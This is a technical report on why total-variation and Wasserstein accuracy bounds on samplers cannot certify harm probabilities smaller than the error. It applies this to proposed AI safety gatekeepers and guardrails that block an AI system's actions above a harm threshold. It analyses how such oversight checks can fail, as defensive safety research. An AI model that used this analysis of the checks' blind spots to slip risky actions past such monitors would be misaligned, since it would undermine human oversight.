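# Why total-variation and Wasserstein accuracy say nothing about probabilities smaller than the error

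## Harm probabilities and two kinds of error

Several proposals for safe AI rely on a separate component that checks each action before the AI system takes it. The component uses a probabilistic model of the world to calculate how likely the action is to cause harm, and allows the action only if that probability is below a threshold, such as one in a million. Much of the appeal is that engineers already reason this way about aircraft and nuclear plants.

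For most world models rich enough to be useful, the component cannot compute the exact probability of harm and has to approximate it. Many approximation methods have proven error bounds, usually in total-variation distance (the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event) or Wasserstein distance (the least average distance that probability mass must travel to turn one distribution into the other). Both measure absolute error. An error of 0.01 is small for most statistical work, but it is ten thousand times as large as a probability of one in a million, so a method that meets this standard can still give a harm probability that is wrong by a factor of thousands.

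### Where the thresholds come from

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, group several existing approaches under the label "guaranteed safe AI" and claim no novelty for the basic design. A guaranteed safe system has a world model, which describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which says which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the model. They rank verifiers from level 0 to level 10. Level 6 is probabilistic inference that would converge to the right answer if it ran forever. Level 8 adds a statement about how far the process has got after a finite time. Level 9 gives a sound bound, a number that the true probability of failure does not exceed. They want level 8 or above for strong guarantees. An approximate inference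 method with a convergence proof belongs somewhere around level 6 or 8, and it is not obvious how to get from there to level 9.

Dalrymple and colleagues do not specify an acceptable probability of harm, but Dalrymple (2024) gives an example in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding thesis of a research programme at ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The thesis describes a "gatekeeper" that deploys an autonomous system only after a proof checker has confirmed a bound on the probability of unsafe behaviour. Its example specification requires a probability below 10⁻⁴ that anyone comes to harm under the AI controller who would have been fine had the AI done nothing.

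The programme has since changed course. In *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the thesis, written in May 2026, Ammann still wants the programme's tools to express upper bounds on the probability of a harmful outcome. But she judges timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely than it once looked. The programme has moved £18m from machine learning into tools for modelling and proof, and applications now start with cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gives the programme's budget as £59m and describes eight cybersecurity projects that share £22m. ARIA has dropped a planned second round of applications to physical systems, and the programme ends in late 2027. The formal language is therefore still meant to express harm thresholds, but the demonstrations ARIA is funding are mostly proofs about software and hardware, which often don't involve probabilities.

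Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) come closest to the actual computation in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* They treat harm as a yes-or-no variable and reject an action if its probability of harm exceeds a threshold C. Nobody knows which theory of the world is true, so they keep a probability distribution over theories and ask what it implies about the harm probability under the true one. They compare this to consulting a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory. A vote could go wrong because the member who is right may be outvoted. Listening to the most pessimistic member would be safe but paralysing, so they listen to the most pessimistic member whose theory is still plausible given the data.

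Their main theorem makes this exact. It concerns the set of theories that each hold at least a fraction α of the total probability of the theories ranked no lower than themselves. If α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true harm probability never exceeds the highest harm probability in that set. The theorem uses the exact distribution over theories. The paper lists efficient estimation of that distribution and conservative correction for the estimator's errors as separate open problems.

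*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a similar filter. A "Scientist AI", which models the world and answers questions about it, estimates the risk of another AI's proposed action. An estimate above a threshold can block the action.

### Posteriors and samplers

An event is a set of outcomes, such as all the outcomes in which somebody is hurt. A distribution on a continuous space usually has a density, a function that gives the probability per unit volume around each point. Integrating the density over an event gives the event's probability.

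The distribution over theories in a Bayesian world model is a posterior: what remains of one's initial beliefs after the data have had their say. With τ for a theory and D for the data,

P(τ | D) = P(τ) · P(D | τ) / Z,

where P(τ) is the prior probability of the theory, P(D | τ) is the probability it gave to the data, and Z is the normalising constant, the sum of P(τ′) · P(D | τ′) over all theories τ′. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one.

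Z is the hard part to compute. Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a toy slot machine with ten arms that explodes if a reward is too high. The rewards depend on an unknown string of ten zeros and ones, so Z is a sum over 2¹⁰ = 1,024 candidate strings, which a computer adds up instantly. With 300 zeros and ones, the sum would have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ terms, too many to add up, although the numerator for any single theory would still be easy to calculate.

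A sampler is an algorithm that produces random draws from a distribution, at least approximately. The most common kind runs a Markov chain, a sequence of random states in which each state depends only on the one before. A simple version starts at some theory, proposes a small random change, and compares the numerators of the new theory and the old one. It always moves to the new theory if the new numerator is larger, and otherwise moves with probability equal to the ratio of the new numerator to the old. The algorithm never needs Z, because Z cancels in the ratio of the two theories' probabilities.

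A chain like this has a stationary distribution, meaning that if the current state follows it, so does the next. The designer arranges for this distribution to be the posterior. Under mild conditions, the state's distribution approaches the posterior as the number of steps grows, but any real run stops after finitely many steps, when the state follows a different distribution, ideally one close to the posterior. To prove how close it is, theorists usually need an assumption about the shape of the target distribution, which here is the posterior. The classic assumption is that the target is log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of its density is a concave function, as it is for a bell curve but not for a density with two separate peaks.

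Write π for the target distribution, the one we want probabilities from, and μ for the approximating distribution that the sampler actually draws from. If the theories themselves make only probabilistic predictions, π can range over pairs of a theory and an outcome: draw a theory from the posterior, then an outcome from the theory. Let A be the harm event, p = π(A) its true probability under the model, and q = μ(A) the reported one. (Bengio and colleagues use the letter q for the whole approximating distribution over theories, which corresponds to μ.)

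### Additive and relative error

Suppose the sampler gives a harm probability of q = 10⁻⁶, and we have a proof that q differs from the true probability p by at most 0.01. Then p lies between 0 and 0.010001. The harm may be impossible, or it may happen about one time in a hundred, which is ten thousand times as often as q indicates.

Now suppose the proof instead bounds the relative error, showing that p is within 1% of q. Then p lies between 0.99 × 10⁻⁶ and 1.01 × 10⁻⁶, which is precise enough for any practical purpose.

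The two guarantees sound alike, and the gap between them doesn't close when the report gets more reassuring. With an additive error of 0.01, even a report of q = 0 only shows that p is at most 0.01. To certify a harm probability below one in a million from an additive guarantee, one needs an additive error below one in a million. A relative guarantee can be quite sloppy and still do the job: if all we know is that p is at most ten times q, a report of 10⁻⁷ is enough to certify 10⁻⁶. (Only the upper side matters for a certificate. A report that is too high costs some useful actions, which is a nuisance, but it doesn't let a dangerous one through.)

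Additive guarantees can still be useful when the error is small compared with the acceptable probability. In the slot-machine experiment, one of the thresholds was C = 0.1, and an additive error of 0.01 would be small compared with that. The difficulty starts when the acceptable probability is smaller than the error.

Some recent proposals already state their rule in relative terms. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), a later paper on the Scientist AI, describes a guardrail that withholds a prediction if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, log(p / (1 − p)), by at least a set threshold compared with abstaining. For small probabilities, an error of 0.01 in the log-odds is almost the same as a relative error of 1%. The paper sets the threshold conservatively to leave room for estimation error, which is sensible if the errors are relative. If they are additive,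 no margin is wide enough. When both harm probabilities are known only to within 0.01 and both reported values are tiny, the true probability could be arbitrarily close to zero after abstaining and 0.01 after releasing, so the rise in log-odds has no upper limit.

### Three sources of error

A reported harm probability can be wrong because the world model is wrong, because μ differs from π, or because the estimate of q rests on a limited number of draws. Write p* for the probability of harm in the real world and q̂ for the fraction of draws that landed in A. Then

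|p* − q̂| ≤ |p* − p| + |p − q| + |q − q̂|.

The error in the world model, |p* − p|, may well be the largest. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if a policy provably meets its specification relative to the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, then the policy meets the specification in reality over n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 10⁻⁴ and n = 100, this bound is 0.99, which allows a 1% chance of failure however accurate the later computation is. This weakens the case for computing one-in-a-million probabilities inside the model, but an untrustworthy computation would add its own error. It would also undermine the remedies for a doubtful model, since the cautious bounds of Bengio and colleagues take the posterior as their input.

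The error from a limited number of draws, |q − q̂|, is the most familiar and in principle the easiest to reduce. If q is 10⁻⁶, a thousand draws will almost certainly contain no harmful outcome, and the estimate will be zero. More draws give a more precise estimate of q, but they don't reduce the difference between q and p, because they all come from μ, which is the wrong distribution.

The remaining error is |p − q|, the gap between the target and what the sampler produces. Guarantees in total-variation or Wasserstein distance concern this error. The rest of this report examines it, assuming the world model is correct and q is known.

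### Why the averages can look fine

People who use samplers have mostly had good experiences with them, but most are computing posterior means, such as the average effect of a drug or the expected demand for electricity next week. An error too small to matter for a mean can still put a small probability off by a factor of thousands.

Suppose the target is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, except that a thousandth of its mass is in a second bell curve of the same width centred at 10. The sampler never reaches the small peak, so μ is the first bell curve alone. The true mean is 0.01 and the sampler's is 0, a difference hardly anyone would notice. The true standard deviation is about 1.05 and the sampler's is 1. If harm means any value above 8, its true probability is about 0.00098, nearly all of it from the small peak, but the reported probability is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶, which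 is too low by a factor of more than a trillion. The usual checks, such as running several chains and comparing their means, would not detect this error if every chain had missed the same peak.

If the target is a mixture, π = (1 − η)μ + ην, where μ is the distribution the sampler draws from, ν is the part it misses, and η is the missing part's share of the mass, then the average under π of any quantity f with values between 0 and 1 differs from its average under μ by η times the difference between its averages under ν and μ. That is at most η. The probability of A is the average of a quantity that equals 1 on A and 0 elsewhere, so the sampler's absolute error is at most η whether A is rare or common. If η is 0.001, that error hardly matters when the probability is around 0.5. But when the missing part is the part with the harm in it, the sampler's probability q is close to zero, the true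 probability p is close to η, and the error is almost as large as p itself.

A sampler can also underestimate the probability of harm when the target has only one peak, though the error is less dramatic than when it misses a peak. Suppose the target is the standard normal distribution, and the sampler gets the mean exactly right but the standard deviation 10% too small. Let harm be a value above 4.75, which has a true probability of about one in a million. The sampler gives it a probability of about 6.5 × 10⁻⁸, which is some sixteen times too low. Both distributions are log-concave, and their curves look very similar when plotted together. The ratio of the target's density to the sampler's grows without limit further into the tail, so the sampler would underestimate the probability of a rarer event by a larger factor.

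## What a total-variation bound leaves open

A typical theorem about a sampler bounds the total-variation distance between μ and π after n steps by some ε. Theorists like this distance because it applies to any kind of outcome and doesn't depend on the units of measurement. Roberts and Rosenthal (2004) use it to measure convergence in their survey, *General state space Markov chains and MCMC algorithms*, and note that if the target is the chain's stationary distribution, the distance never grows as the chain runs. A bound on the distance also determines exactly how far apart p and q can be, and for rare events they can be very far apart relative to their size.

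### Three equivalent definitions

In symbols, the definition used so far, the largest difference over events, is

TV(π, μ) = max over all events A of |π(A) − μ(A)|.

A single number therefore covers every event at once, including the harm event, and nobody has to specify the harm before running the sampler.

If the distributions have densities π(x) and μ(x), the distance is also half the integrated absolute difference between them:

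TV(π, μ) = ½ ∫ |π(x) − μ(x)| dx.

To see why the two agree, take the region where π has the higher density. Both distributions have a total mass of one, so the amount by which π exceeds μ in this region equals the amount by which it falls short everywhere else. No event separates the two distributions better than the region itself, and the difference there is half of the total. (Some authors leave out the half. In *Extremum Problems with Total Variation Distance and their Applications* (2013), for example, the distance runs up to 2, so a value of 0.02 there is 0.01 here.)

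The remaining definition uses a coupling, which is a way of drawing a point from each distribution together, with any dependence between the two draws. The total-variation distance is the smallest probability, over all couplings, that the two draws differ. To achieve this minimum, we lay one density over the other. The overlap has mass 1 − TV(π, μ). With that probability, we draw one point from the overlap and use it for both draws. Otherwise, we draw one point from the part of π that exceeds μ and another from the part of μ that exceeds π.

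If the total-variation distance is 0.01, we can think of the sampler as delivering a perfect draw from the target 99% of the time. The bound doesn't restrict what the target would have produced in the other 1%, which could include all of the harm. Robust statistics has a similar model, Huber's contamination model, in which a fraction r of the data comes from an arbitrary distribution. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey of decision-making under worst-case distributions, points out that the contaminated distribution is then within a total-variation distance of r of the clean one.

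### The interval for the true probability

Suppose the distance is at most ε and the reported probability is q. Then

max(0, q − ε) ≤ p ≤ min(1, q + ε),

and every value in this interval is possible.

The inequalities follow directly from the first definition, together with the fact that a probability lies between 0 and 1. To show that every value is possible, we need a target for each p in the interval that gives A the probability p and is still within ε of μ. Start from μ and change only the total mass of A, leaving the proportions inside A and outside A as they were:

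π = p · μ(· | A) + (1 − p) · μ(· | not A).

Here μ(· | A) is the distribution of a draw from μ given that it lands in A. If the weight were q instead of p, the formula would give μ. Changing the weight from q to p only moves a mass of |p − q| between A and its complement, so the total-variation distance between π and μ is exactly |p − q|, which is at most ε. If q is 0, μ(· | A) is undefined, and any distribution on A can replace it. At the upper end of the interval, where p = q + ε, the construction moves a mass of ε from harmless outcomes into A.

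De Bock (2026), in *Computing lower expectations with respect to total variation distance and chi-squared divergence*, proves a more general result for finite sets of outcomes. He finds the lowest average that any quantity can have under a distribution within a given distance of a known one. Moving probability from the outcomes where the quantity is highest to the outcome where it is lowest gives this average. For a quantity that equals 1 on A and 0 elsewhere, the lowest average is max(0, q − ε), and applying the same argument to the complement of A gives the highest average.

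The upper end of the interval is never below ε, so even a reported probability of 0 cannot certify that the true probability of harm is smaller than ε. When q is at most ε, the lower end is 0, so the harm may also be impossible. Certifying the example specification in Dalrymple's thesis, a probability below 10⁻⁴, therefore requires ε below 10⁻⁴.

The reports can also rank two actions in the wrong order. If ε = 0.01 and the reported harm probabilities are 10⁻⁹ for one action and 10⁻³ for the other, the true probabilities could be 0.01 and 0, respectively.

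### A worked example

A sampler that misses a small peak, as in the earlier example, comes close to the worst case constructed in the proof. Bou-Rabee, Mitra and Wibisono (2026), in *Tail-Sensitive KL and Rényi Convergence of Unadjusted Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, plot a standard normal distribution, N(0,1), together with the mixture 0.99 · N(0,1) + 0.01 · N(10,1), which has a small second peak around 10. The two curves nearly coincide on an ordinary scale, and the difference in the tail is clear only on a logarithmic scale.

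In their example, the normal distribution is the target and the mixture is the approximation, because they worry about samplers that put mass where the target has almost none. For harm probabilities, the dangerous mistake is the opposite, putting almost no mass where the target has some, so we swap the roles. The target π is the mixture, and the sampler draws from μ = N(0,1). Total-variation distance is symmetric, so the swap doesn't change it.

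The difference between the two distributions is

π − μ = 0.01 · (N(10,1) − N(0,1)),

so their distance is 0.01 times the distance between two bell curves centred at 0 and 10. Those two curves barely overlap, and the distance between them is 0.9999994. The distance between π and μ is therefore just under 0.01.

Let harm be the event that X is above 7. A standard normal variable exceeds 7 with probability 1.28 × 10⁻¹², and a normal variable centred at 10 does so with probability 0.99865. Hence

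q = 1.28 × 10⁻¹²,

p = 0.99 × 1.28 × 10⁻¹² + 0.01 × 0.99865 ≈ 0.00999.

The sampler's probability, q, is too low by a factor of almost eight billion. Given q and a total-variation bound of ε = 0.01, p could be anywhere from 0 to just above 0.01, and its actual value is 99.9% of the way to the upper end.

The same pair of distributions gives very different relative errors depending on where the harm begins:

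| Harm event | Reported q | True p | p − q | p / q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X > 1 | 0.159 | 0.167 | 0.0084 | 1.05 |
| X > 3 | 0.00135 | 0.0113 | 0.00999 | 8.4 |
| X > 5 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 35,000 |
| X > 7 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹² | 0.00999 | 0.00999 | 7.8 × 10⁹ |
| X > 9 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.00841 | 0.00841 | 7.5 × 10¹⁶ |

The absolute error hardly changes from row to row and never exceeds the bound, while the ratio grows by sixteen orders of magnitude. This is because total-variation distance is based on the difference between densities. At X = 10, the target's density is about 5 × 10¹⁹ times the sampler's, but the difference between them is only 0.004. According to Bou-Rabee and colleagues, total variation controls discrepancies additively, whereas the Kullback–Leibler and Rényi divergences control them through ratios (in one direction only).

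### When the bound is informative

The bound is still useful for events much more probable than ε. A reported probability q has a relative error of at most ε/q, so with ε = 0.01, a reported probability of 0.5 is correct to within 2%, and one of 0.1 to within 10%. At q = 0.02, the true value can be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.03, which is still precise enough for some purposes. At q = 0.01, the true value can be as low as 0.

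If several harms are mutually exclusive, the bound also limits their combined underestimate. The amounts by which the sampler underestimates them add up to at most ε, because together they form a single event. With ε = 0.01, the sampler can underestimate at most ten such harms by 0.001 or more. This helps somewhat with a long list of moderately likely harms, but the limit is far too loose for rarer ones, since it allows 10,000 of them to be underestimated by one in a million each.

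A more serious objection is that the interval describes the worst case over all targets within ε of μ, but targets aren't chosen adversarially in practice, so a particular approximation may do far better. *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Subedi, Reichelt and colleagues, 2026) tested a diffusion model, a neural network that generates samples by gradually removing noise, on a two-dimensional mixture of bell curves with known tail probabilities. For an event with a true probability of 0.0069, the model's own probability was about 4% too high. For rarer events the error rose to 8%, then 15%, then 23% at a true probability of 1.4 × 10⁻⁵.

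Their numbers also give a lower bound on the total-variation distance. For the most common of these events, the two probabilities differ by 0.00025, so the distance is at least that large, which is 18 times the probability of the rarest event. Even the tightest total-variation bound could not have guaranteed an upper limit below about 0.00027 on the rarest event's probability, although the model's value for it was correct to within a quarter.

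So the worst case can be much too pessimistic. The trouble is that Subedi and colleagues could tell how good the model was only because they already knew the right answers, and a safety check would not have them. The relative error also grew steadily as the events became rarer, so it would be rash to assume that it stays modest at 10⁻⁹. (The paper's main contribution is a faster way to estimate the model's own rare-event probabilities, with speed-ups of 9 to 1,413 times over plain sampling on a climate emulator. That helps to pin down q but doesn't bring it any closer to p.)

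The usual way of training generative models is another reason to distrust their tails. According to *An Extreme Value Perspective on Learning Stress Laws* (2026), developers typically train these models to fit the bulk of a distribution, so rare events have little influence on the result. *Radial Tail Repair* (2026) warns that diffusion and flow models may reproduce the bulk well and still get the frequency or size of extreme events wrong, and proposes correcting the tail after training.

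### Narrowing the interval with extra knowledge

The interval is exact if all we know is q and ε. If we know more about the target, we can sometimes rule out most of the interval.

We might also know that the target gives zero probability to every event to which the sampler gives zero probability. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* notes that much of the work on worst-case distributions adds this condition. It forces p to be 0 when q is exactly 0. But if q is positive, however small, p can still lie anywhere in the original interval, because the targets in the proof only reweight μ and so satisfy the condition. In the two-peak example q was 1.28 × 10⁻¹², so the condition holds but doesn't narrow the interval.

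Knowledge of the tail's shape can do much more. A sub-Gaussian distribution is one whose tails lie below those of a bell curve. If we know that the target is sub-Gaussian with mean 0 and variance parameter 1, the standard tail bound gives

P(X > 7) ≤ exp(−7²/2) ≈ 2.3 × 10⁻¹¹,

which rules out the second peak at once. But this certificate owes nothing to the sampler. We could have written it down without drawing a single sample, and it is only as good as the assumption about the tail. It also works only for harms that lie far from the centre. A bound on the tails is no use if the harmful outcomes are a small, odd-shaped set in the middle of the distribution.

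We may also know the family the target belongs to, but not all of its parameters. In *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2018) study the relative change in a rare event's probability, P(A), when a parameter changes slightly, measured by the derivative of log P(A) with respect to that parameter. The usual Cramér–Rao-type bound on this derivative grows like 1/√P(A), which makes it useless for rare events. Their bound holds simultaneously for all events with probability e⁻ᴹ. For a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and an uncertain mean, it is √(2M).

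For a probability of one in a million, M is 13.8 and √(2M) is about 5.3, while the Cramér–Rao bound is about 1,000. If we know that the sampler's mean is off by 0.01 and everything else is right, we can conclude that the probability of any one-in-a-million event changes by little more than 5%. The total-variation distance between the two curves is 0.004, which alone would allow a true probability of 0.004, four thousand times the reported one.

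But the parameters have to be accurate. In the earlier example, both distributions were bell curves, and a standard deviation 10% too small still made a one-in-a-million probability sixteen times too low. Heavier tails require a different kind of information. *An Extreme Value Perspective on Learning Stress Laws* proves relative accuracy far out in the tail for an idealised generator when the tail falls off roughly like a power law, but the proof assumes that the generator is given the distribution of directions in which extreme outcomes lie. For a posterior over theories of the world, it isn't clear where that information would come from.

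### Expected loss

Some decision rules weigh harms by their severity instead of comparing a probability with a threshold. If a loss L always lies between a and b, then

|E_π[L] − E_μ[L]| ≤ ε · (b − a),

where E_π and E_μ are the averages under the target and under the sampler. Roberts and Rosenthal show that no smaller multiple of b − a would work for every such loss. The error is thus proportional to the range of the loss, and a single catastrophic outcome can make that range enormous, even if it hardly ever occurs.

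For a particular loss, the exact worst case comes from removing a mass of ε from the outcomes with the lowest losses and putting it on the worst outcome. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* gives the formula, which in words is

worst-case expected loss = ε · (largest possible loss) + (1 − ε) · (average of L over the worst 1 − ε of the sampler's outcomes).

The first term is ε times the size of the catastrophe, so it is the same whether the sampler assigns the catastrophe a probability of 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻¹².

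Suppose that, in the two-peak example, X above 7 means a loss of £1 billion and any other value means no loss. The sampler's expected loss is about a tenth of a penny, while the true expected loss is just under £10 million. An action with an expected profit of £1,000 apart from this risk would look well worth taking on the sampler's figures, but would actually lose nearly £10 million on average.

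Rescaling the losses doesn't help. If we set the catastrophe to 1, so that every loss lies between 0 and 1, the error in the expected loss is at most 0.01. But a loss of £1,000 is now 10⁻⁶, so the error can still be ten thousand times as large. To know the expected loss to within £1,000, we would need ε to be at most one in a million. Some samplers can achieve this, and the computation required depends on the target.

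If the loss has no upper limit, a total-variation bound does not limit the error in its average, however small ε is. Total-variation distance depends on how much mass is misplaced, not how far. Moving a mass of 10⁻¹² from 0 to 10¹⁸, for example, raises the average of X by a million. The earlier claim that averages are usually accurate applied only to quantities between 0 and 1.

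## What a Wasserstein bound leaves open

Wasserstein distances depend on both how much probability mass is misplaced and how far it has to move. If every draw from the sampler is slightly off, the total-variation distance can be 1 while the Wasserstein distance is tiny. The Wasserstein distance is the more sensible measure for most purposes, but a slight error can change whether an outcome is harmful.

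### Definitions and uses

Take a coupling of the two distributions, with X drawn from π and Y from μ. The Wasserstein distance of order 1, W₁, is the smallest average of |X − Y| that any coupling achieves. For a general order k,

W_k(π, μ) = min over couplings of (E |X − Y|ᵏ)^(1/k).

(Most papers write W_p, but here p is already the true harm probability.) A higher order gives more weight to long moves. As the order goes to infinity, the distance becomes W_∞, the smallest distance that |X − Y| never exceeds under the best coupling. The distances increase with the order, so a bound on W₂ implies the same bound on W₁, but not the reverse. They also depend on the units of measurement, so switching from metres to millimetres multiplies them by a thousand.

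*Fundamentals of Stein's method* (2011) uses a second definition of W₁, the largest difference between the averages of f under π and under μ, over all functions f whose slope is at most 1. If electricity demand changes by at most 50 megawatts per degree, and the sampler's temperature distribution is within 0.1 degrees of the target in W₁, then the expected demand is correct to within 5 megawatts.

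The probability of an event is also an average, but of a quantity that jumps from 0 to 1 at the event's boundary, so its slope is unbounded there. Suppose π puts all its mass on one point just inside A, and μ puts all its mass on a point 10⁻⁹ away, just outside. Then p = 1 and q = 0, although every Wasserstein distance between them, including W_∞, is 10⁻⁹. A Wasserstein bound alone therefore doesn't limit the error in an event's probability, whereas a total-variation bound limits the additive error.

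### Small masses far away

A bound on W₁ allows errors far from the boundary as well as close to it, as long as the distant errors involve little mass. Moving a mass m a distance L produces a W₁ error of at most mL, so a bound of ε on W₁ allows a mass of ε/L to be misplaced by a distance L.

In the two-peak example, the sampler misses a peak that holds 1% of the mass and is centred 10 units away. We can couple the distributions by using the same draw 99% of the time and adding 10 to it otherwise, which moves draws by an average of 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. No coupling has a smaller average, because the means differ by 0.1, so W₁ is exactly 0.1. That is a tenth of a standard deviation, which would be acceptable in most applications, but the sampler's probability of exceeding 7 is too low by a factor of almost eight billion. *Convergence of Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Liu, Mazuelas and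 colleagues, 2026) analyses the same kind of mixture and obtains W₁ = εm for a peak of mass ε at distance m, so W₁ can be small even when the sampler misses a distant peak entirely.

To rule out a missed peak of mass 10⁻⁶, we need W₁ below 10⁻⁵ if the peak is at a distance of 10, and below 10⁻⁶ if it is at a distance of 1.

### Adding a margin

A Wasserstein bound becomes useful if we ask the sampler a slightly different question. Instead of the probability of harm, we ask for the probability of coming within a distance r of harm. Write A_r for the set of all outcomes within r of A. Then

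p ≤ μ(A_r) + (W_k / r)ᵏ.

The proof uses the best coupling of X and Y. If X lands in A, then either Y is within r of X, and so lies in A_r, or X and Y are more than r apart. The first case has probability at most μ(A_r). By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with average a exceeds t with probability at most a/t. The average of |X − Y|ᵏ is W_kᵏ, so the second case, where |X − Y|ᵏ exceeds rᵏ, has probability at most (W_k/r)ᵏ.

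The bound can't be smaller than its second term, however small μ(A_r) is. With a distance of 0.001 and a margin of 0.1, that term is 0.01 for W₁ and 10⁻⁴ for W₂, both far too large to certify a probability of one in a million.

If we know that the sampler's density is bounded, we can remove the margin, but the additive error grows. The standard normal density never exceeds 0.4, so widening the event "X is above some threshold" by r adds at most 0.4r to its probability. For W₁ = 0.001 and r = 0.05, this gives p ≤ q + 0.02 + 0.02. *Fundamentals of Stein's method* uses a bound of this type to turn W₁ closeness to a normal or exponential distribution into closeness of all threshold probabilities. The additive error is now 0.04, forty times the Wasserstein distance, and it has all the usual problems of additive errors.

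### Distances that leave less slack

If W_∞ is at most r, then X and Y are never more than r apart, so p ≤ μ(A_r) with no added error term. We would like this kind of guarantee, but samplers rarely provide it. Two bell curves with the same centre and slightly different widths are infinitely far apart in W_∞, because the gap between matching points grows without limit in the tails. *Shifted Composition III* (2024), a paper on the error analysis of samplers, calls an assumption in W_∞ too stringent for its intended applications.

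Orlicz–Wasserstein distances are a compromise. They replace the power |X − Y|ᵏ with a faster-growing function. Altschuler and Chewi (2023), in *Faster high-accuracy log-concave sampling via algorithmic warm starts*, use the version based on ψ(x) = exp(x²) − 1. The distance W_ψ is the smallest λ for which some coupling satisfies

E exp(|X − Y|² / λ²) ≤ 2.

The exponential makes long moves extremely expensive, even for a tiny mass. Applying Markov's inequality to ψ(|X − Y|/λ), whose average is at most 1, gives

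p ≤ μ(A_r) + 1 / (exp(r² / W_ψ²) − 1).

The table compares the slack for the various distances.

| Distance | Slack when the distance is 0.001 and the margin 0.1 | Margin needed for a slack of 10⁻⁶, as a multiple of the distance |
|---|---|---|
| W₁ | 0.01 | 1,000,000 |
| W₂ | 10⁻⁴ | 1,000 |
| W₄ | 10⁻⁸ | 32 |
| W_ψ | about 10⁻⁴³⁴³ | 3.7 |
| W_∞ | 0 | 1 |

Some rows are harder to achieve than others. Altschuler and Chewi show that W_ψ is at least a constant times W_k/√k and at most 1.2 times W_∞. The gaps can be infinite. Between a single point and a distribution with exponential tails, every W_k is finite but W_ψ is infinite. If the distribution is a bell curve instead, W_ψ is finite but W_∞ is infinite. *Resolution of a Conjecture on Shifted Rényi Divergence* (Aggarwal, 2026) proves a lemma about average displacements which implies that W₁ is at most 0.83 times W_ψ.

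The earlier example of a sampler whose standard deviation is 10% too small, with harm above 4.75, shows how much the choice matters. Multiplying each draw from the target by 0.9 gives a draw from the sampler, so the two are 0.1 times a standard normal variable apart. This makes W₂ equal to 0.1 and W_ψ at most 0.164. With the best margin, about 1.9, the W₂ bound certifies only that p is below 0.0036. The W_ψ bound with a margin of 0.65 gives

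p ≤ 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.13 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻⁶,

which is less than three times the true value of one in a million.

In the two-peak example, on the other hand, W_ψ is at least 2.6, compared with a W₁ of 0.1. A sampler that misses the small peak cannot have a good Orlicz–Wasserstein guarantee, so a proof of such a guarantee would rule the mistake out. (Altschuler and Chewi introduced the distance to sampling for another reason. It can be turned into a bound on Rényi divergence by adding noise, and Bou-Rabee and colleagues use it in the same way.)

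### One number for margin and slack

The Lévy–Prokhorov metric combines the margin and the slack in a single number. It is the smallest ε for which

π(A) ≤ μ(A_ε) + ε and μ(A) ≤ π(A_ε) + ε

for every event A. Equivalently, it is the smallest ε for which some coupling keeps the two draws within ε of each other except with probability ε. It is never larger than the total-variation distance, since a coupling in which the draws usually coincide certainly keeps them close. Gibbs and Su, in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, include it in their review of ten such measures and the inequalities between them.

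Setting the margin equal to the additive error in the inequality for W₁ shows that the Lévy–Prokhorov distance is at most √W₁. For W₁ = 0.001, that gives a margin and an additive error of about 0.03 each. The metric is convenient for proving that distributions converge, but it is poorly suited to rare harms because the two numbers have no reason to be equal. We might accept a margin of 0.03 metres but not a 3% chance of disaster. It makes more sense to keep them separate, with one number for small shifts that affect every draw and another for large shifts that affect a few. *Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025) draws a similar distinction between local and global perturbations.

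### The exact worst case

The margin inequality is simple but not quite tight. Researchers in distributionally robust optimisation have found the exact answer. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, consider all distributions within a given transport distance of a baseline and ask for the highest probability that any of them gives to A. In the notation used so far, with a bound of δ on W_k, their result is

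highest possible p = μ(A_u), where u solves E_μ[dist(Y, A)ᵏ ; dist(Y, A) ≤ u] = δᵏ.

The expectation counts only draws within u of A. (The formula requires A to be closed and the left side of the equation to vary continuously with u.) An adversary with a limit on total transport, measured as mass times distance, would move the mass closest to A first and work outwards until reaching the limit. The worst-case probability of A is therefore the sampler's own probability of landing within u of A, with no added error term, but u can be much larger than δ.

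For the two-peak example, with the event that X is at least 7 and W₁ = 0.1, solving the equation gives u ≈ 4.98. The adversary moves everything above 2.02 to 7, which produces a harm probability of 0.0217, about twice the true probability. The simpler margin inequality gives 0.026.

Blanchet and Murthy apply the formula to an insurer that goes bankrupt if claims exhaust its reserve. Their baseline replaces the sequence of claims with Brownian motion, a continuous random path that is easier to analyse. They use simulated claims to choose a transport bound that contains the real process with high probability. With an initial reserve of 250, the Brownian model gives a ruin probability of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁶. The worst case within the bound is 0.0065, which is what the Brownian model would give with a reserve of 74. An approximation that is accurate for large reserves gives about 0.0006, so the worst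 case is 11 times too high and the baseline is too low by a factor of nearly a trillion.

This example also shows why Wasserstein distances are useful. A path with jumps never coincides with a Brownian path, so the total-variation distance between the two models is 1 and their densities can't be compared. A useful bound requires a distance that takes into account how close the paths are.

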